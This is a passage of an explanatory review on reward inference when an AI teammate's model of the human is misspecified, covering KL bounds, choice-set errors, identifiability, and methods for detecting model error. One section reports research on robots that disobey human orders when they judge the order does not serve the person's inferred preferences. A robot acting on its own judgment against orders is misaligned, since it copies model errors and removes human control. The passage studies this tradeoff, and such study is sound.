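Here a_t is the action the person took at step t, in situation s_t. Behavioural cloning maximizes the same kind of sum by changing the policy, whereas reward inference keeps the human model fixed and can change only the goal. If a cook walks past the onions without seeing them, a model in which cooks see everything can explain this only as a random slip or a preference for tomatoes.

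To measure how wrong the human model is, Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between it and the person's real policy, π*:

KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π*(a|s) · log[π*(a|s) / π̃(a|s)]

The divergence is the average, over the actions the person takes, of how much the model underestimates their probability on a logarithmic scale. If a cook goes left 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.09. If the model predicts 99 per cent, the divergence is 0.43, because the model assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to the right turns that the cook makes 20 per cent of the time. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true value, θ*.

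### When a tiny error ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any such task, any human model and any set of recordings, they construct a possible person whose policy differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and for every goal. Each recorded action is the most probable one for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

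"Half" is too strong as a general claim. If the possible rewards run from 0 to 1 and the teammate infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25, a quarter of the maximum. The argument does support a quarter and, more importantly, the conclusion that the error in the reward need not shrink as the model improves.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction with a person who makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. The person gets more reward from low numbers when θ is near 0 and from high numbers when it is near 1. The only recording shows the person choosing 1, so the teammate infers that θ is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, this person vastly overrates a tiny interval around the recorded choice, which makes the numbers in it a billion times as probable as they would otherwise be. The true θ can therefore be near 0. The interval can be so narrow that the person still hardly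 ever picks a number inside it, so the person's actual policy is almost identical overall to the one the teammate assumes.

The construction is adversarial because it starts from the recordings and then defines a hypothetical person whose quirk falls exactly on the recorded actions. New recordings of the same person would almost never show the quirk. The proof also doesn't cover games like *Overcooked*, where players choose from only six actions, so such narrow intervals can't exist.

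### When a small error stays small

The positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity, with a constant c that is greater than zero. Under it, Hong and colleagues show that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average model error

The model error is averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. If c is 0.5 and the average model error is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most (2/0.5) × 0.1 = 0.4, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.63. This bound is useful if θ is the value of a goal worth between 1 and 4 points, but it excludes very little if θ is a landing position between 0 and 1. Halving the distance requires cutting the average model error to a quarter, because the bound applies to the squared error.

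Strong log-concavity concerns the curve that shows how the log-probability of an action changes with θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c, so it can have only one peak. With plenty of recordings, the bound follows from this shape in three steps:

1. The teammate's estimate lies at the peak of the average curve for the recorded actions. At a distance d from the peak, the curve is lower by at least (c/2)d².
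2. No model can predict a person's actions better on average than the person's own policy does. At the true goal, the human model falls short of that policy by exactly the average KL divergence.
3. The true goal therefore lies below the peak by no more than the divergence, so (c/2)d² can't exceed it either.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on c, which is small when behaviour reveals little about the reward. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between an option worth θ points and one worth nothing. The curve bends at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The rate is 0.25 when θ is 0. When θ is 4, the person picks the first option 98 per cent of the time, which reveals little about how much better that option is, and the rate is only 0.018. If θ can lie anywhere from 0 to 4, c is 0.018, and a model error of 0.1 allows a distance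 of 3.4 on a scale of 4.

Hong and colleagues defend the assumption with an example about ice cream. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. More generally, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become attractive again as θ rises further. But they also give a simple case that violates this condition, on a three-by-three grid. Going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A teammate that sees the person go up could therefore infer either a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in its model could change which it infers.

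### The bound in simulation and with recorded pilots

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small model errors led to only small reward errors under more natural biases. In their gridworlds, a simulated person walks towards a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point. The person goes astray on 30 per cent of moves. In one set of tests the person underestimated this risk, and in another they cared too little about later rewards, while the teammate assumed they had neither bias. The error in the inferred reward grew with the model error, and no small model error produced a large reward error.

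The same result held in a version of Lunar Lander where one player flies alone and the teammate has to infer where the landing pad is. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much power they needed to move sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

For the test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people and fitted one behavioural clone to all their flights. Like the people, the clone often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways. The teammate's model started as a near-optimal pilot, and the estimate of the landing position improved as the researchers mixed in more of the clone.

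This is encouraging, but mixing in the correct answer always moves a model in the right direction, whereas researchers who refine a model of people don't have the correct answer and may add a bias that people lack. The clone also averages over ten pilots, and the inferred reward was a single number. In the experiments, the two errors rose and fell together, as the theorem predicts, but this doesn't establish that people's policies are log-concave.

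### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

Larger errors can make inference worse than no inference at all. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with one bias each, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. A simulated teammate observed each person's actions and calculated the probability of each possible reward, using either the person's actual bias or an assumption of noisy rationality.

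When the teammate knew the bias, it could often infer what irrational people wanted better than what rational people wanted. In small random tasks, every kind of bias except loss aversion improved the inference at some strength, given 30 steps of behaviour. On an icy grid, for example, a hole lies on the way to a large reward, and a smaller reward is closer. A rational walker makes a detour round the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 point or nothing. A short-sighted walker who plans five steps ahead goes for the small reward only if it is worth 1 point, so only this walker's route reveals the small reward's value.

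The effect also appeared in a driving task with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, among other things. Drivers who planned only a few steps ahead left the road to overtake when they cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged. Chan and colleagues report the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the teammate assigned to the true reward. The last column converts it to a probability.

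| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Guessing among four rewards would also give 25 per cent, so the drivers who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing.

The advantage disappears if the teammate has the wrong model. Suppose the walker can plan only four steps ahead, so it does not see the large reward beyond that and takes the small one. A teammate that assumes noisy rationality expects someone who wanted the large reward to have gone to it, so it concludes that the small one must be worth nearly as much. Across the random tasks, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more harm than the biases did when the teammate knew about them. It could even leave the teammate worse off than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs.

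Even a roughly correct model of the person's bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a teammate that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A teammate also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, one in which rewards count for less the later they come and one in which the person plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once.

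The results of Chan and colleagues are also a reason to test a teammate with more than the kind of partner it assumes. If both the partner and the teammate's human model are noisily rational, the model is exactly right in every test. A short-sighted or overconfident test partner could reveal errors that such tests miss.

### Options the person never considered

A teammate can know how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet with flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

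This goes wrong because the noisy-rationality formula divides by a sum over all the options. If the flashy packet is the only option, the shopper buys it with probability 1 whatever their tastes are, so the purchase gives no evidence about those tastes. Suppose the robot wrongly counts both packets as options, and thinks it equally likely that the shopper values the cheap packet 2 points above the flashy one or 2 points below it. With β = 1, a shopper who preferred the cheap packet would buy the flashy one only 12 per cent of the time. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the robot is therefore 88 per cent sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. After three it is 99.8 per cent sure, and more purchases of this kind would only add to its unfounded confidence.

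Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds with lava, where the person demonstrated a route and the robot inferred what the person cared about. They measured regret, the reward lost when the robot acts on what it inferred from the wrong list of options instead of the right one. The table gives the average regret.

| Robot's list compared with the person's real options | Best option is on both lists | Best option is only on the robot's list |
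|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | 0.04 | Cannot occur |
| Adds some | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because the person would choose the same option from either list, so swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret in such cases is zero if errors in both directions are equally likely. In practice they may not be, since a designer who knows a task well will probably credit a beginner with too many options more often than too few.

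The figure of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases. The median regret was zero, but the worst case lost 24.7 points. In such cases the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. For example, a person may have only two routes, both long and full of lava, and take the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly believes that shorter routes with less lava were available. The chosen route is then the worst of those the robot considers, so it infers that the person prefers lava and longer routes.

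Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of listing too many options, because a robot whose list includes the worse route can infer that the person avoided something. In their example, such a robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, though it also wrongly inferred that they liked long walks. A long list doesn't help in the supermarket, where the shopper noticed only one packet and so had nothing worse to turn down. There, the extra option misleads the robot. The same could happen in a kitchen if a beginner always uses the left-hand pot because they haven't noticed the other one. A teammate might keep the left-hand pot free for them when pointing out the second pot would be more helpful.

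### Which errors a method can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which kinds of error in the model of the human do no damage, rather than bounding the damage from an error of a given size. An error is harmless by their looser standard if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. Their stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a teammate has to choose between two imperfect plans. Their results assume unlimited recordings of the human's behavior.

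A method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors under either standard. Assuming noisy rationality works much better under the looser standard. It still leads to the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often in every situation, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. A clumsy or easily distracted cook could meet this condition, but the short-sighted walker and a cook who habitually walks the wrong way round the Coordination Ring kitchen do not, because their most frequent action is sometimes a mistake.

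Under the stricter standard, the noisy-rationality model is robust only to a wrong value of β. That error only rescales the inferred rewards, so the order of policies doesn't change.

None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose a teammate assumes a rate of 0.99, so that a point one step from now is worth 0.99 points today. Any reward can be altered by adding 990 points for stepping up to the pot, subtracting 10 for each further step spent there, and subtracting 1,000 for leaving. If the cook leaves after one step, the penalty for leaving is worth 0.99 × 1,000, or 990, at the time they arrive, which cancels the bonus. The altered reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, so the teammate can't tell from recordings which is correct. But if the cook's real rate is 0.98, the penalty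 is worth only 980, and each one-step visit to the pot gains 10 points. If the bonuses and penalties were a thousand times larger, visiting the pot would outweigh everything else in the kitchen.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far wrong the inference can go. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. With even a small error in the discount rate, or in how the person's surroundings respond to their actions, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

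Small errors in the modelled policy can be worse still, and can completely reverse the inferred order of preferences. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 values one soup 0.01 points above another. They choose it 50.25 per cent of the time. If the model's estimate is half a percentage point too low, the teammate infers the opposite preference. This does almost no harm if the person doesn't mind which soup they get, but it does more if they care a great deal and choose almost at random because they are struggling with the controls.

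Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance to compare rewards. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for soup are very close even though they lead to opposite behaviour, and rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart even though they lead to the same behaviour. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits a person's behaviour, when more than one usually does. That assumption rules out alternatives like the pot bonuses, which is one reason the two groups reach such different conclusions about discount rates.

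Hong and colleagues give a bound for a wrong discount rate, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 points, and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a model error of up to 500. If c is 0.5, the squared error in the reward could be as large as 2,000, although it cannot exceed 9 in their gridworlds. Their experiments are better evidence than this bound that a slightly wrong discount rate can be harmless.

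The negative results are also worst cases, because one pair of rewards that the method confuses breaks the guarantee, even if the method works for nearly all others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the rewards that the teammate considers. They also prove that a method is robust to small errors in the policy exactly when very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour. This condition cannot hold if every conceivable reward is allowed, but it may hold for a short list of goals. For example, a cook who wants onion soup and one who wants tomato soup soon reach for different ingredients, so a small error in the human model won't make one look like the other.

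A teammate can't learn both a person's biases and their goals from the same recordings through a preference for simple explanations alone. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article that combines and extends their own results. Some simple but useless explanation always fits, for example that the person is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did. The teammate therefore needs outside knowledge about people or their likely goals. A short list of goals provides such knowledge, but only helps if it includes the person's real goal.

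## Whether an autonomous teammate can notice that its model is wrong

If the person's real goal is missing from the teammate's list, watching the person for longer can make the teammate surer of a wrong goal. The argument has three premises:

1. The teammate compares only the goals that its model contains.
2. The probabilities of those goals must sum to one.
3. Each action shifts probability towards the goals that predicted it best, even if they all predicted it badly.

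A wrong goal can therefore approach certainty just by fitting less badly than the others.

Suppose the list contains goals A and B. Goal A gives a certain action a probability of 0.3, and goal B gives it 0.2. The person wants something else and takes that action ten times in a row. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the probability of A is now

0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰) = 98.3%

But the probability that someone who wanted A would take that action ten times in a row is only about 6 in a million. The 98 per cent depends only on the ratio between the two predictions, so it would be the same if they were 0.03 and 0.02.

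A teammate that keeps track of its uncertainty can still fail to notice that its model is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a robot with a full probability distribution over goals only compares those goals with each other, and never checks whether any of them is correct. The same goes for agents that match a person to the closest policy in a library or the closest group of play styles.

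### When every listed goal fits badly

In this example, a check of absolute fit would reveal the error. Goal A predicts the action on about three turns in ten, and the person took it on all ten.

The check has to compare what happened with what is typical of someone pursuing A, because a low probability alone does not show that the model is wrong. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. It is more informative to count how often the person takes the action. Someone pursuing A would take it seven or more times in ten turns only about 1 per cent of the time, so a designer could set an alarm to go off at seven.

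Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per block would produce at least one false alarm in about 27 per cent of games lasting 300 steps, or 30 blocks of ten. Raising the threshold from seven to nine almost eliminates false alarms but misses more real errors. If a person with an unlisted goal takes the action 60 per cent of the time, an alarm at seven catches them in 38 per cent of blocks and an alarm at nine in only 5 per cent. These figures also assume that turns are independent, but people repeat their habits, which makes long runs more common and causes more false alarms.

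A robot can most easily detect that its model is wrong when a person takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then switch to a safe default behaviour. But a noisily rational model assigns every option on the robot's list at least a small probability, so this check detects an error only when the person does something that isn't on the list.

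A robot can also infer the wrong reward even when that reward fits the person's behavior well. In one of Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds, the simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal square, because in ordinary language a goal is where one stops. All of those routes are poor, and the person demonstrates a long one that crosses lava. The robot assumes the person could also have chosen a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. Every route the robot considers is the best one for some reward, so it can always find a reward that explains what it saw. In this case it inferred a badly wrong reward, and checking for actions it couldn't explain would not have revealed the error.

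### When two explanations predict the same behaviour

Some errors would remain even with unlimited observation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that a machine already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The machine must recover p and R from the behaviour p(R).

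The task has too many solutions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them. A cook who always makes tomato soup fits all of these descriptions:

| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses |
|---|---|
| Tomato soup | Takes steps that lead to it |
| To avoid tomato soup | Takes the steps that serve this wish worst |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what they are doing at each moment | Takes whatever action is rewarded immediately |

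The second row reverses both the reward and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as negating two numbers leaves their product unchanged. Without some assumption about the planner, a machine can't rule out a reward under which its own plan does at least half as much damage as the worst possible mistake.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any planner and reward into a program for the behaviour. Another short instruction turns that into a program for the fixed routine in the third row. The fixed routine is therefore always among the simplest explanations. The double negative is nearly as simple as the original,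 since it adds only two minus signs.

They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these useless ones. Their evidence is that human biases vary in detailed ways and that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures.

One reply to this conjecture is that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists separate the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and they find simple laws useful even though a "law" that listed every event would fit as well. If human behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain both, and the fixed routine would then not make the program any shorter.

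The reply weakens the conjecture but doesn't deal with the double negative. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so ten extra bits would make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely. But changing the programming language can easily add or remove ten bits, so the result would depend more on the language than on the cook. People may also have no single reward in their heads, in which case there is no correct pair for the machine to find.

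The designer of a practical teammate can easily exclude the double negative, in which a person wants the opposite of what their actions pursue, by assuming that people mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They note that people often agree about how irrational others are, so people must share assumptions of this kind. In *Overcooked* the choice between the two explanations hardly matters, because the reward is known and the teammate only needs to predict its partner's moves, which are the same under both. The explanations call for opposite kinds of help only when the teammate has to work out what the person wants.

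Milder versions are harder to exclude. A cook who always uses the left-hand pot may prefer it or may not have noticed the other one. Both explanations are reasonable, and they predict the same behaviour until somebody points out the second pot. If that happened, the teammate could learn which explanation is right, which it could not do with the double negative.

### When the revealing situation never arises

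Training may never expose an error in the teammate's model of its partner. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, every Fictitious Co-Play partner made onion soup, so even an alarm that detected such errors perfectly would not have gone off during training. It could still help later, when a real person picks up a tomato, if the designer leaves it on.

A teammate's own actions can also prevent the behaviour that would reveal its model is wrong. Suppose it fills every pot with onions as soon as the pot is empty. A partner who wants tomato soup sees that no pot will be free by the time they return from the distant tomatoes, so they fetch plates instead. From then on, everything they do fits the goal of making onion soup. The teammate's predictions come true because it has removed the alternative, so a longer game only produces more misleading evidence.

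People can similarly hide a model's errors by adapting to the agent. In Carroll and colleagues' Cramped Room games, people learned to keep a corner clear for an awkward agent. An agent that monitored collisions would have detected fewer over time and might have taken this as evidence that its model of people was good.

### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

Several groups have tried to build the missing check into the robot's model of the person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use β, which sets how reliably the person in a noisy-rationality model chooses the best action, as a measure of the robot's confidence in its model, and re-estimate it as the person moves.

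The robot is a small quadcopter that has to cross a room where someone is walking. Its model assumes that the person takes the shortest path to a known destination, so the value of a step is minus the total distance the person walks to get there, including that step. If the destination is 5 metres straight ahead, a 1-metre step forwards has a value of −5 and a 1-metre step sideways has a value of −6.1.

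| β | Chance of a forward step | Chance of a sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 49% |

One sideways step raises the odds of the low β by a factor of nearly 29,000, while a forward step lowers them by a factor of only about two, so the robot loses confidence much faster than it regains it. To stop old surprises from counting for ever, the program gradually evens out its belief across about ten possible values of β.

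When β is low, the predicted positions of the person spread across the room, and the quadcopter leaves more space. It rejects any point on its path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1 per cent. The limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic but expect constant replanning to make up for it.

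The experiments replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adjustable β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three versions did about equally well. In another test, people walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The adjustable version kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its destination sooner. In the last test, people visited two known destinations and then returned to their starting point, which wasn't on the robot's list. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

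The result is useful because a robot can become more careful without identifying what it got wrong. But the walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the quadcopter, and the model assumes that people don't react to it. A teammate in a shared kitchen needs to account for how people respond to it.

A model can also fit poorly in absolute terms without lowering the robot's confidence. With β at zero, the model predicts random actions, so confidence falls only when random choice explains the person's actions better than the listed goals do. Suppose that six actions are available in the example of goals A and B. Random choice gives the repeated action a probability of 1/6, compared with 0.3 under A, so ten repeats are about 360 times as likely under A, and the robot's confidence wouldn't fall. If A rates that action highest, a larger β fits even better, so confidence would rise. Goal A with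 a very reliable person would then explain all ten actions almost perfectly, and the alarm based on counts would stop working too.

A better alternative to A would be a model that learns how often the person takes each action, without assuming a goal. One standard rule estimates each action's probability as (times seen + 1) / (turns so far + 6). This rule gives the ten repeats a probability of 1 in 3,003, about 56 times what A gives them at its original β. If the model starts with a probability of 10 per cent and A and B share the rest, its probability is more than 90 per cent after the ten repeats. But this model can't be used to infer what the person wants, and it could also become more probable than a correct goal if the person pursues that goal in a habitual way.

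Confidence-based prediction therefore handles some cases where the model fits poorly. It can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, and it can't detect an error if the situation that would reveal it never arises.

### Testing whether a correction fits any known goal

People sometimes show a robot what they want by moving its arm. Bobu and colleagues adapted the same idea to this kind of teaching, in tasks where a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model contains three things a person might care about: moving smoothly and efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

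The program tries 19 ways of weighting these concerns and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. For each combination, it calculates how probable the person's demonstration is compared with 1,500 computer-generated movements. If the best value of β is low for every weighting, the demonstration doesn't fit any goal in the robot's model.

Twelve people gave demonstrations in four tests.

| What people tried to do | Did the model include it? | What the robot inferred |
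|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No goal, with low confidence in all of them |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting position | No | In some cases avoiding the laptop, with high confidence; in others no goal |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | An unclear answer from a single demonstration, and the right goal from all 12 together |

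The change of starting position shows that an error can easily stay hidden if the robot never encounters a situation that reveals it. From the new position, some people's natural path away from their body also kept clear of the laptop, so the robot's model could explain their demonstrations and nothing indicated that it was wrong. Other people went close to the laptop, and their demonstrations exposed the error. A robot that serves only one person might see only demonstrations that hide it.

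The last test produced something close to a false alarm. By the robot's formula, the best way to stay near the table is to lower the cup at once and then slide it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot's model included their goal but didn't predict how they would pursue it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act.

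A second version handles short pushes while the arm is moving. It compares the person's push, u, with u*, the weakest push that would have produced the same change in the things the robot knows about:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 10. If the weakest equivalent push is 9, the difference between the squares is 19. If the weakest equivalent push is 2, the difference is 96, and β is about a fifth as large. In the second case, the robot can't account for most of the push, so the person was probably trying to change something else, such as the angle of the cup.

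The robot then decides how much to learn from the push:

new weights = old weights − α · w · (change in the known features)

The step size is α, and w is the estimated probability that the push concerned something in the model. Ordinary methods set w to 1, so the robot learns from every push. To estimate w, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to make specified corrections. Pushes that concerned something in the model gave significantly higher values of β (p = .0017), and the researchers used these examples to calibrate the robot.

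In the main experiment, 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person did four tasks with both the new method and an ordinary one. The methods performed about the same in the two tasks where the model included what people had to correct. In the other two, the new method brought the robot significantly closer to the movement that the researchers had asked people to teach (p = .001). Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, such as having to undo earlier corrections. But they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task as they wanted or for understanding them.

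One would expect those ratings from a method that ignores what it can't explain. It keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the cup stays at the wrong angle. The calibration also relied on researchers who knew what each person was trying to correct, and that information wouldn't be available in an ordinary home.

The fit test detects poor fits but, like confidence-based prediction, can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. It can also miss an error for a long time if the person's real goal usually coincides with a listed one. Bobu and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as the model becomes richer, because some listed goal will explain almost any single demonstration. A longer list is more likely to include the real goal, but if that goal is missing, the robot needs many varied demonstrations to notice.

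### Following orders when the model looks wrong

A robot could do as it is told instead of ignoring what it can't explain. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and chooses whether to obey. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then takes the action that looks best. If its model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, this robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it can recognise an order that doesn't serve the person's preferences.

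The advantage can disappear if the model lacks something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that affected their value, robots whose models lacked some features obeyed too little and could earn less than a fully obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still eventually gained as much as possible from acting independently. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This partly conflicts with Bobu and colleagues' warning that a richer model makes errors harder to detect.

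One test for features missing from the robot's model has the robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether any set of preferences would make that order the best choice. If it finds none for too many of the orders, it keeps obeying permanently. In simulation, robots with missing features earned more with this test than without it, and robots with complete models lost nothing.

For example, suppose a robot's model of a person's preferences includes only price. If price is all that matters to the person, either the cheapest or the most expensive of ten coffees must be best for them. If they order any of the other eight, they care about something else or have made a mistake.

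The test becomes much weaker as the robot learns about more features. Ten randomly generated options with nine features each are so spread out that every option is best for some set of preferences. In the standard simulation, which has ten options and ten features, a robot that lacked only one feature would therefore pass the trial whatever the person ordered, even if that feature was the one the person cared about most. The test can still detect a model that lacks many features.

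Obedience also helps when two explanations predict the same behaviour, because the robot can follow an order without deciding which is right. The robot still assumes that orders express what people want, and it copies their mistakes. Because the person decides what happens during the trial period, they may also reveal wishes that a more active teammate would have suppressed. But ten orders cover only the situations that come up in those ten rounds.

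### Asking questions and collecting new games

A teammate that relies on its own probabilities may not ask what the person wants. Suppose that helping with the wrong goal loses 10 points and asking a question loses 1. If the teammate gives goal A a probability of 98.3 per cent, asking would avoid an expected loss of only 0.17 points, so it doesn't ask. The alarm for poor fit has to trigger the question instead. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask when its confidence is low for every goal.

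The wording of the teammate's question also matters. "Onion or tomato?" offers only goals from the list, and a person who wants something else may pick the nearer one. With an open question, the person can name an unlisted goal, but the teammate must then understand the answer and be able to act on it. The simulated residents in *PACT* never tested this, because the program always supplied the correct intention.

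Questions can also settle ordinary ambiguities, such as whether a cook has noticed the second pot. If the teammate asks some questions on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm, it may learn about wishes that the person has had no chance to show. In the strict version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, even answers don't help, because answering is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their own wishes would answer against them too. So a designer has to assume that people mostly answer sincerely.

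Carroll and colleagues suggested refitting the simulated partner to games that people play with the current agent, which would make the partner more like real people. But refitting wouldn't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, and if the agent always acts in the same way, the new games could miss the same situations as the old ones. For example, if the agent fills every pot with onions, a thousand new games may contain no tomato soup.

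The teammate therefore has to give the person a chance to act in some of those games, for instance by waiting beside an empty pot. Suppose one person in ten would make tomato soup if they could, and each game has a new player. If the teammate always waits, researchers need 29 games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one tomato cook. If it waits in only 5 per cent of games, they need about 600. The team delivers fewer soups when the teammate waits, so a designer who judges the teammate only by its score in each game will tend to train it not to wait.
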